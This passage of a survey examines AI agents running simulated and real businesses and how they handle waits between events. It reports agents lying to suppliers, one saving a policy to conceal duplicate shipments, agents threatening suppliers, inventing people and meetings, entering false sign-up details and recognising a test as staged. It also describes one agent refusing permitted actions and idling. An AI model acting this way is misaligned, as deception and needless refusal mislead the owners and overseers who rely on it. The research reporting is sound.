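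Stating the date relation works only for changes that the harness tracks. The agent has to discover other changes itself, such as a new price or a cancelled repair. In *LiveGeo* (2026), which tests agents on geographical tasks in a changing simulated world, agents did most of their checking at the start. They observed every change that mattered in only 12 to 14% of runs. In those runs, they reported the changes correctly about three-quarters of the time but reached the right decision only 40 to 43% of the time.

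Saved experience can make agents check even less. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had to use software whose interface might have changed since an earlier task. Without saved experience, they read the documentation in every run where only the documentation gave the required fields. With it, at most 6% did so, even when the experience was out of date. They copied their earlier command instead.

The short records that let an agent resume after a wait can become outdated. If the record contains last month's order form, the agent may reuse it even though the supplier has since changed the quantity field from single bearings to boxes of ten. Agents in the experiment often recovered if they checked the result of their action. The model Qwen3.8-Flash checked every time and nearly always corrected its mistake. In the workshop example, the agent would open the order it had just placed and see ten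 bearings instead of one in time to cancel.

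## Simulated businesses

An agent that runs a shop must return to it hundreds of times, and what it should do each time depends on orders and promises it made days or weeks earlier. Researchers can simulate the shop to skip the time between visits and run months of trading in an afternoon. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published the first widely used test of this kind, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. According to Anthropic, which later ran a real shop with the company, Andon Labs wanted to find out whether models can work for days or weeks without human help. Other researchers have since simulated online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending simulation, lists five of these later tests.

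### A vending machine and its clocks

In Vending-Bench, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search tool and orders from them by email, and the goods reach its storeroom days later. A second model, called the sub-agent, does the physical work, such as moving cans from the storeroom to the machine. When the agent finishes for the day, it calls a tool that advances the simulation to the next morning.

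These tasks are difficult only because the model has to keep doing them for months. It can use only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has to save anything it will need later, such as a supplier's address, with note-taking tools.

One person also ran the business for five hours and got through 67 simulated days, or about 4.5 minutes per day. An agent's run took 5 to 10 real hours and about 25 million tokens. If such a run covered 100 simulated days, each day took the agent 3 to 6 minutes, close to the person's pace.

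The person therefore worked for 5 hours, while the simulation covered 1,608 hours, more than 300 times as long. Nobody waited those 67 days, so an email that was a week old in the simulation had reached the person about half an hour earlier. A real shopkeeper would find a week-old email much harder to remember. The comparison is fair for the quality of the work, but it doesn't show how a person or an agent would keep a business going over two real months.

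Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average over five runs than the person did in one. However, every model in the test went bankrupt in some runs. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried, but they did only one run.

### Mistaking a delivery date for a delivery

The most common failure began with a supplier's email confirming an order. Suppose the email gives 12 March as the expected delivery date. On the morning of the 12th, the agent tells the sub-agent to restock the machine. The goods don't come until later that day, so the sub-agent reports that they aren't in the storeroom. The agent only has to wait for the delivery email or check again the next morning. Instead, it decides that something has gone wrong and starts trying to fix it.

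Different models then went wrong in different ways:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.
- In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could resolve the missing delivery. Later, it began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness carried out none of them for about 1,300 messages.
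- Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up because it believed it was out of money, although it still had about half of its starting balance.
- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after it wrote that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then found the date on a delivery email that had been in its inbox for most of that time, and worked out that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock. It had the sub-agent try again, and sales resumed.

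The loss in these runs came from agents returning a few hours too early and misreading what they found, not from the wait itself. In the survival model, it therefore lowers r, the chance of resuming correctly, rather than raising the risk per hour of waiting. A harness could prevent much of this loss by waking the agent to restock when the delivery notice arrives, instead of letting it act on the expected date. Su and colleagues' remedy, a note on how the dates are related, would probably help too.

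### Skipping days for no reason

In most runs, the agent eventually stopped selling anything but kept sending messages or skipping days. Sonnet's sales lasted 102 simulated days on average, and Haiku's lasted 8.

The researchers then changed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, with five runs at each level. When the fee was $5, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not raise sales, even though the agent had more money for stock and could not go bankrupt from waiting. The agents often got stuck skipping to the next day again and again without ordering anything.

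The researchers suggest that a recurring cost gives the model a reason to act, but five runs of one weak model can't establish that. The runs do show that a skip tool makes idleness very easy, because wasting a day takes only one tool call. Someone reading the log can distinguish this idleness from waiting only by checking whether a delivery was pending.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

With a limit of 30,000 tokens, an agent's history fills up after some weeks of simulated time, and each new message then pushes out the oldest one. To test whether this was why sales stopped, the researchers compared the average day on which each model's history filled up with the average day on which its sales ended.

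| Model | History full (day) | Sales end (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers took this to suggest that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

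Nine averages are too few to support that inference. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro; the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81.

There is no good reason to leave out Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the higher figure wouldn't prove that full memory causes failure. An agent that has failed may skip day after day and write little, so the failure itself can delay the filling of its memory. That may be why Gemini 2.0 Pro's memory didn't fill until day 111, 86 days after its sales had ended.

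The day the history becomes full is also the wrong day to look at, because the agent may lose nothing important then and lose the record of an order weeks later. If lost records slightly raised the risk of failure on every later day, sales would end at scattered times after the history was full. In seven of the nine models, sales did end after that point. Lost records can't explain the failures of Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales ended well before it.

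The researchers have better evidence from an experiment that varied the memory directly. They gave GPT-4o mini a history of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with longer histories. The delivery mistake also suggests that memory limits weren't the cause, because an agent can misread an expected date while the email is still in its memory. The researchers are therefore probably right that agents mostly failed for other reasons, although the correlation is weak evidence for this. A more direct test would be to check whether the fact the agent needed was still in its history in each failed run.

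### A full year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to 365 simulated days and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It has suppliers who overcharge or switch the goods, trusted suppliers who go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

An agent can't reach the end of the simulated year just by skipping days. Its $500 would cover the daily fee for only 250 days, and the simulation ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day.

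GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then added three models. The newest scores come from a Chinese news item published in November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
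| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These figures are averages of five or six runs, and the results vary a good deal between runs. Claude Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about $2,100, so its lead over Grok 4.7 is uncertain.

The best models no longer stagnate. Andon Labs reports that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers.

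Andon Labs found that models still misremember prices very often, which made it hard to decide when a false statement to a supplier was a lie. It counted a statement as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up. Opus 5.5 met this standard when it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices.

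Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it should not tell suppliers about duplicate shipments. Because an agent rereads its notes on later days, a note like this can prolong misconduct, whereas a lie in one email affects one negotiation.

The final balances don't show whether agents still assume that an order has arrived because its delivery date has come. An agent could make this mistake every week and lose only a few hours of sales each time, provided it checked again the next morning.

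新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation as a test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it assumed the bankruptcy was staged, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, since the designers had built in failing suppliers and refund demands. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs considers its caution only part of the reason for its low score.

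In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes earlier games in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Competition makes skipping a day riskier because a rival may change its prices overnight, for reasons no designer planned, despite an agreement made the day before.

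### Consequences that arrive later

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback in Vending-Bench comes too soon. An agent that sets a price too high sees lower sales the next day, when the decision is still recent in its history. In many real businesses, the effects of a bad decision appear after dozens of other decisions.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store to test this. The agent chooses from 98,843 products with real demand records from a Chinese wholesale site. The store holds no stock. When a customer orders a product, the store immediately buys it from a supplier, who sends it to the customer. The customer's payment reaches the store's cash balance only after delivery and a further delay.

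Strong sales can use up the store's cash because it buys products before customers' payments arrive. The agent starts with RMB 2,000. If a product costs RMB 50 to buy, 40 orders use the whole sum, and the store can't fill any more until the first payments come in. Some orders end in a refund or a bad review. This outcome is set when the customer orders but revealed later, so the agent has to trace a complaint back to a product it chose some time ago. The agent can see changes by suppliers, such as a higher price, as soon as it looks.

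The simulation advances hour by hour, and the agent gets a turn every 12 hours, or 730 turns in a year. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, three times each. The ReAct harness is a minimal loop of reasoning and tool calls. The Hermes harness adds memory, planning and the ability to run code.

| Operator | Final net assets (RMB) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 217,610 | 8,311 |
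| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52,930 | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 7,257 |
| Fixed program | 24,480 | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct | 20,660 | 815 |

The people had never run an online store, but the best agent earned only 27.3% as much as they did. The fixed program, which checked the store once a day and filled empty places from the daily market report, did better than six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. Qwen3.7-Max's first place among the agents is uncertain, because its three runs in Hermes varied so much that the standard error of their average is about RMB 19,000, nearly three times its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Such variation is far too small to explain the gap between people and agents.

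Net assets were 53% higher on average in Hermes than in ReAct. Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse in Hermes, while Qwen3.7-Max almost tripled its result. Hermes adds several abilities at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from memory.

Many agents gradually did less. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took every 30-day period in the year, calculated the share of turns in which the agent used at least one tool, and reported the lowest share. People scored 100%, and the agents scored between 10.6% and 99.4%. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of its turns early on but 23% by the end of the year. A growing share of its remaining actions were checks on suppliers, while it looked for few new products and rarely changed prices.

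Doing less is sometimes reasonable, because a well-stocked store may need nothing on a given morning. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes earned the most, even though its activity fell to 22% in its quietest month. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct acted in almost every turn and earned about a third less. Still, agents that used more tools and tried more products generally earned more.

Three of the runs went wrong in ways that bear directly on persistence:

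- Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover. It still had 523 turns and did nothing to the store in 355 of them.
- Qwen3.7-Max had a false end date in memory. On day 282, it believed that the year would end on day 285, so it stopped filling empty places in the store with 83 days left. It corrected the error only when day 285 had passed and the simulation continued.
- Claude Opus 4.8 came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. In fact, demand for each product was independent. It went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

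A harness could have prevented Qwen's mistake by adding a line to each turn's summary with the number of days left. Opus's mistake would have been harder for a harness to prevent. Opus formed a wrong theory about customers, saved it, and kept acting on it for most of a year.

### Rules that agents write and ignore

*YC-Bench* distinguishes between what an agent has written down and what it then does. The agent runs a start-up with $200,000 for a simulated year, choosing contracts and assigning eight employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, and the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures.

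The model's history holds only the last 20 turns, but a scratchpad for notes appears in the prompt at every turn. An agent that doesn't write a dishonest client's name there will lose it and may make the same mistake again.

He and colleagues tested 12 models, running each three times. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each finished with more than $1 million on average, and seven models finished below their starting capital. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The three leaders wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one.

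The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns but ended with about half its starting capital. At turn 7 of one run, it wrote down how to calculate whether it could finish a contract by its deadline, and that it should take one contract at a time. At turn 8, with these rules in its prompt, it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. Even Opus 4.6, which kept a list of clients to avoid, accepted a contract from one of them in August of its weakest run.

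These results agree with *TriggerBench*, in which models could recall a fact when asked but did not act on it. They also qualify the advice to store a good record before a wait, because a model may have the right record in its context and still do something else. The harness can enforce rules that are simple enough for ordinary code, such as a list of forbidden suppliers.

In another test, He and colleagues let four models keep more of their history. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. All four did worse with histories longer than that. The exact numbers mean little with only three runs per setting, but the pattern matches Vending-Bench, where GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000.

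### Different ways to skip time

Designers have to decide when the simulated clock moves and what information the agent keeps when it does. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) sets unusually strict rules in SMB Bench, where a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. At 5 a.m. each day, the model starts a new conversation with an overview of the business and its own notebook, which holds up to 32,000 bytes, or roughly 5,000 English words. The only other information that remains from earlier days is in the business's databases.

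| Test | What moves the clock | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | The agent skips to the next morning | The latest 30,000 tokens and its notes |
| MerchantBench | 12 hours pass between turns | A shortened history, plus a memory in Hermes |
| YC-Bench | The agent jumps to the next scheduled event | The last 20 turns and its notes |
| SMB Bench | The agent ends the morning | Its notebook |

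*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) instead keeps a whole year of an online store's tool calls in the context window, with a separate memory beside it. Eighteen models ran the store five times each, and none did well on all seven measures. The designs differ in too many ways for their scores to be compared. Running the same business both ways would show how much an agent loses when its conversation restarts each day.

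The rule for moving the clock also affects what the agent has to do while it waits. In YC-Bench, the jump to the next event works like an event trigger. In Vending-Bench, a three-day delivery takes three skips, with a report on the machine each morning, which resembles polling once a day. Neither design makes the agent work out how long to sleep, although agents can plan for later dates. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), which simulates a start-up for 500 days, the strongest agents wrote programs to forecast when customers would pay and how much cash would be left. Most of the leading models still struggled to avoid bankruptcy.

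### What skipping time removes and keeps

Simulated businesses preserve the sequence of events. An agent places an order, deals with other matters, and later has to connect a delivery or a complaint with what it did before. If the simulation skips ahead a day at a time, the agent has to resume its task 364 times in a year. If a single failure to resume correctly could ruin the business permanently, the agent would have to succeed 99.8% of the time to have an even chance of reaching the end. Real agents can recover from many errors, so the requirement is less severe, but few other tests require an agent to resume so often.

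Simulated businesses run much faster than real ones. In YC-Bench, a simulated year took between 3 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the model. That leaves hardly any time for a login to expire, a server to restart or the provider to replace the model, so these tests provide almost no information about the risk per hour of real waiting.

Simulations also prompt the agent to continue when it stops. When a Vending-Bench agent sent a message without using a tool, the harness sent a prompt to continue its mission, hundreds of times if necessary. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered only because these prompts kept coming after it had stopped working on the task. In an ordinary harness, a message without a tool call ends the loop, so the business would have stayed closed until somebody noticed.

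Interruptions are rare as well. In Vending-Bench 2, new email arrives only at night, so an agent never has to interrupt an order to deal with a customer's email or decide whether a supplier's failure to reply by noon matters. Twelve rounds of bargaining take at least 12 days, whereas a real supplier might take ten minutes or two weeks to answer a single message.

In most simulations, the agent's thinking also takes no simulated time. In YC-Bench, the clock moves only when the agent advances it, no matter how long the model reasons or how many commands it issues. A response to a sudden shortage has the same result whether the agent takes a minute or an hour to produce it. *Gaia2*'s timed tasks, which penalise slow responses, show that ignoring thinking time can hide a large weakness.

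Finally, the designers of these simulations script every change in advance or set its odds. As He and colleagues acknowledge, YC-Bench has no random outside events, and its only disruptions come from dishonest clients. MerchantBench is more varied because its demand follows real sales, including the peaks around Chinese shopping festivals. Even there, a supplier can raise its price, delay a shipment or withdraw a product, but it can't send the wrong colour and then dispute the invoice. The Arena's rival agents are the main source of unplanned surprises.

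Simulated waits may cause more forgetting and distraction than quiet real ones because they can add more to the agent's history. If a simulation wakes the agent every morning during a three-day delivery, the agent has three more reports in its history by the time the goods arrive. An agent that sleeps through a real three-day delivery adds almost nothing to its history.

Researchers could measure the difference by running one business both ways, with the same suppliers and events. Half of the agents would skip the nights, and the other half would wait through them for a real month. Since a suspended agent uses no tokens, the slow half would not have to cost much more than the fast half, and dozens of agents could wait at once. Andon Labs has moved some of its testing out of simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start their own businesses and try to sell to real customers.

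## Real businesses run by agents

An agent running a simulated shop can skip to the next morning, but one running a real shop has to wait for deliveries, staff and customers, and return to its task when they are ready. The evidence so far consists of case reports. Most follow one agent in one shop, with no second run for comparison, so they can show that a failure happens but not how often.

Andon Labs ran or helped to run most of these businesses, and it benefits from publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the company's San Francisco shop beyond marketing, and admits that writing about it helps the company. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Andon Labs has announced that it is opening up its platform. Most of the published stories are about agents losing money, so the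 most likely bias is that funny mistakes get reported more than ordinary days.

People also do more of the work than the headlines suggest. Andon Labs' staff may help an agent with ordering and restocking for a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in company offices. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the idea behind the first machine as an agent running a business with no human input.

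### A month in an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of these shops. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The waits were real, although Andon Labs staff, who restocked the shop, also played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge.

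A month of messages would not fit in the context window, so the agent had tools for keeping notes, for example on its balance and expected cash flow. The shop lost money. The causes in this table are inferences from Anthropic's descriptions:

| What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind | Poor judgement |
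| The agent quoted prices for tungsten cubes without researching them, and sold below cost | Poor judgement, and a harness that did not show the purchase price clearly |
| Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a cube | Manipulation by customers |
| For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Invented information |
| It announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Lost memory, or pressure from customers |

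Only the last of these might be a failure of memory across a wait. The agent may have forgotten its decision, or it may have had the decision in its context and given in to the next request anyway. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree, which could explain the reversal without any forgetting, but it also calls learning and memory substantial challenges in this phase. To tell which happened, researchers would have to check whether the decision was in the model's context when it issued the next code.

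On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

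Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, in which security explained that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. Afterwards the agent behaved normally.

This was a coherence failure, but waiting probably didn't cause it, because the exchange continued through the night. Anthropic does not know what triggered it. Parts of the set-up misled the agent, whose instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack. The invented meeting is the detail most relevant to waiting, because an agent that resumes from its notes has no other memory of what happened. A harness could reduce the risk of false notes by linking each note to the message or order that supports it.

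### Better tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase gives no exact starting point for that phase, because the companies kept changing the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

Two of the new tools helped directly with waiting. A customer-management system tracked customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders outside the model's context, and another tool let the agent set reminders for itself. Other changes dealt with judgement and manipulation. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering.

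Anthropic says requiring the agent to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Before quoting for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. In the first phase, it had promised some deliveries so early that even an agent with perfect memory would have had to break those promises days later.

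The companies also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic suggests that the business may have begun to make money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

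Staff also sometimes arrived to find that the two agents had been chatting until morning about "eternal transcendence", in one case for 12 hours and 47 minutes by Cash's count. Customers were presumably asleep, so the agents had little to do. If each message woke the other agent, the pair had no way to stop talking. Stricter prompts eventually solved the problem, but a harness could also have suspended both agents until a customer wrote or a delivery came.

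The models, tools and instructions all improved, and Anthropic's employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so it's impossible to say how much each change contributed. People also had to approve every purchase, so the results would not necessarily show whether the agent sometimes forgot what it had bought. A person could have caught a duplicate order before it reached a supplier.

Manipulation remained a problem. One employee convinced the agent that a colleague called Mihir had been elected its chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in. Anthropic then lent the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Slashdot describes how they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, after which the business went bankrupt. Better records of past orders would not have stopped the reporters from persuading the agent to do this.

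### The café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, manages the staff who make and serve the coffee. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it earned 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in two weeks. By 12 May, sales had reached $5,700, but Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon Labs hoped that most of this spending was on setup.

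*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) describes a columnist's visit in June, when a screen on the café wall showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000, a loss of 93.8% since 15 March. That starting sum is about $28,000, so the reported budgets differ. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still not making a profit in November. It had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many of those days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

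The agent was good at many one-off jobs, such as getting a permit for outdoor seating, but had more trouble with recurring orders. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the agent's limited context window was the likely reason for the surplus gloves and napkins. Once an old order drops out of the window, she said, the agent completely forgets what it has ordered. A stored list of actions should prevent this. Her explanation is plausible but speculative, and the orders alone cannot confirm it, because an agent can also buy 6,000 napkins at once through bad judgement.

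Forgetting past orders explains the late bread less well, because an agent that forgot yesterday's order would be more likely to buy twice than to buy nothing. To order on time, the agent has to remember a daily deadline that its messages may not mention. A scheduled wake-up before the bakery's deadline would address that. Ordering the right amount is a separate forecasting problem.

Some of the odd orders clearly had other causes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The agent probably didn't know what equipment the kitchen had, and the harness could have given it a list. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because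 fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. In that case, it remembered the problem but chose a bad solution.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café. A barista who had worked under both described Gemini as relaxed and flexible, while GPT-5.5 checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But on the day of the visit, the café had no buns because the agent hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

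The new model's other faults have different explanations. It accepted a booking for a 150-person event and forgot to tell the staff. That looks like a failure of memory across a wait, since the agent had to act on the booking before the event. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, although the driver had no key or door code. The agent knew the delivery time but failed to work out that the driver wouldn't be able to get in.

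The columnist's visit can't show which model manages better. The café had almost run out of money by then, which may be why so much was missing from the menu. Prices, stock and staff routines had also changed since April. A fair comparison would need two similar cafés, or one café that switched between the models several times.

### A forgotten staff policy in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, with instructions to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and hired the staff, although Andon Labs is their legal employer.

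One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

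The harness had evidently kept the policy, since the search found it, but nothing brought it back into the model's context when the worker was late. A harness therefore has to retrieve records when they are relevant as well as save them. For example, it could add the policy to the prompt whenever someone logs a late arrival.

Memory explains only part of the delay. According to 快科技's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese news item based on other media reports, Luna first proposed a written warning after it found the policy, and recommended dismissal only when staff prompted it further. If that report is right, Luna remained lenient even with its own rules in view. The final decision is also weak evidence of what Luna would have done alone, because asking whether someone is still a good fit hints at an answer.

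Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. By August, the shop had made sales but no profit, and a visitor in September found no customers. The obvious reasons are poor judgement about what to sell and where, and perhaps the limits of a shop that many people visit out of curiosity. Attendance can hardly explain these results.

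### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) gave several agents the same task at the same time. The fullest account is Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, payment services, web hosting and email, and could create helper agents. They had to deliver every product within 24 hours and could not send unsolicited messages to possible customers.

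| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest to largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |
| Imaginary agent that does nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Astra came first in MMM-Bench but made no sales. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had made a large profit in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where the simulation supplied the customers. In MMM-Bench, the agents had to find their own, and all 12 sales came through Google advertising. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none.

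Astra's $113 lead over second-placed Fable could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the loss for each business on Andon Labs' results page, is about −$100 to $325. One business, which sold printed programmes for funerals, accounted for half of Fable's total loss. It also had the highest revenue of the five, $338 from two sales, so it must have spent about $840. Astra's lead over Neon is harder to attribute to chance.

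We can learn little from these results about memory across waits, because the 24-hour rule excluded long deliveries and the whole test lasted just over three days. Faisal mainly describes problems of judgement, such as Neon promising customers things it did not have. Neon also entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

### When a profit score rewards doing little

A new business usually spends money before it earns any, so a short test scored only on profit can wrongly rank an agent with a sound business below one that has done nothing. Suppose an agent pays $200 for a website and advertising in its first three days, then makes $15 a day. After 77 hours it has lost about $200, but it breaks even on day 17 and is $1,105 ahead after 90 days.

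Seasonal businesses have the same problem. The test ended on 3 December, so an agent selling to Christmas shoppers paid for its launch but could not earn anything in the three weeks before the holiday.

However, more time would not necessarily have made Fable profitable. Its losses and revenue imply that it spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. At those rates, a longer test would have increased the loss. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, almost enough to cover its spending. The 77-hour test was too short to show whether an agent could learn to sell that well in a few more weeks.

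According to Andon Labs, Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the company also thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. The agent happened to be right about the score, since all 15 businesses lost money, but it had hardly tested whether anyone wanted its products.

An agent is right to wait when it expects a particular event, can do nothing useful before then, and is ready to act when the event comes. An agent that has ordered a spare part and set a trigger for the delivery meets all three conditions. Astra did not meet the third. A shop waits for buyers, but according to Faisal, Astra applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it refused people who wanted to buy, including an actor who plays Santa and was free before the deadline.

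Doing nothing could be the right response to some requests. If an owner wants the highest bank balance on Thursday and no idea looks profitable, the agent should keep the money and explain why. To reward that decision without rewarding idleness, a benchmark could run for longer and publish the result of doing nothing as a baseline. It could also record how long each agent was inactive with no order, reply or test pending.

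### Sleep and haste between events

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a separate experiment that shows more directly than final balances how agents spend the hours between customers. Seven agents each had a computer, $300 and 72 hours of clock time, and were told to make as much money as they could. None earned anything from a customer. Almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, and one, called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

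Sleeping made little sense for the assigned goal, because an agent with no customers could still have improved its product or tried another. It made more sense as a way to limit the cost of running the models. The experimenters spent about $2,800 on this, or $400 per agent, which is more than each agent's starting money. If the businesses had paid those bills, every hour asleep would have improved their results. MMM-Bench left such costs out, but at the Stockholm café they can exceed a day's sales. A quiet business needs an agent that costs little while asleep and wakes when a customer arrives. A fixed 40-hour sleep saves money but doesn't wake the agent for customers.

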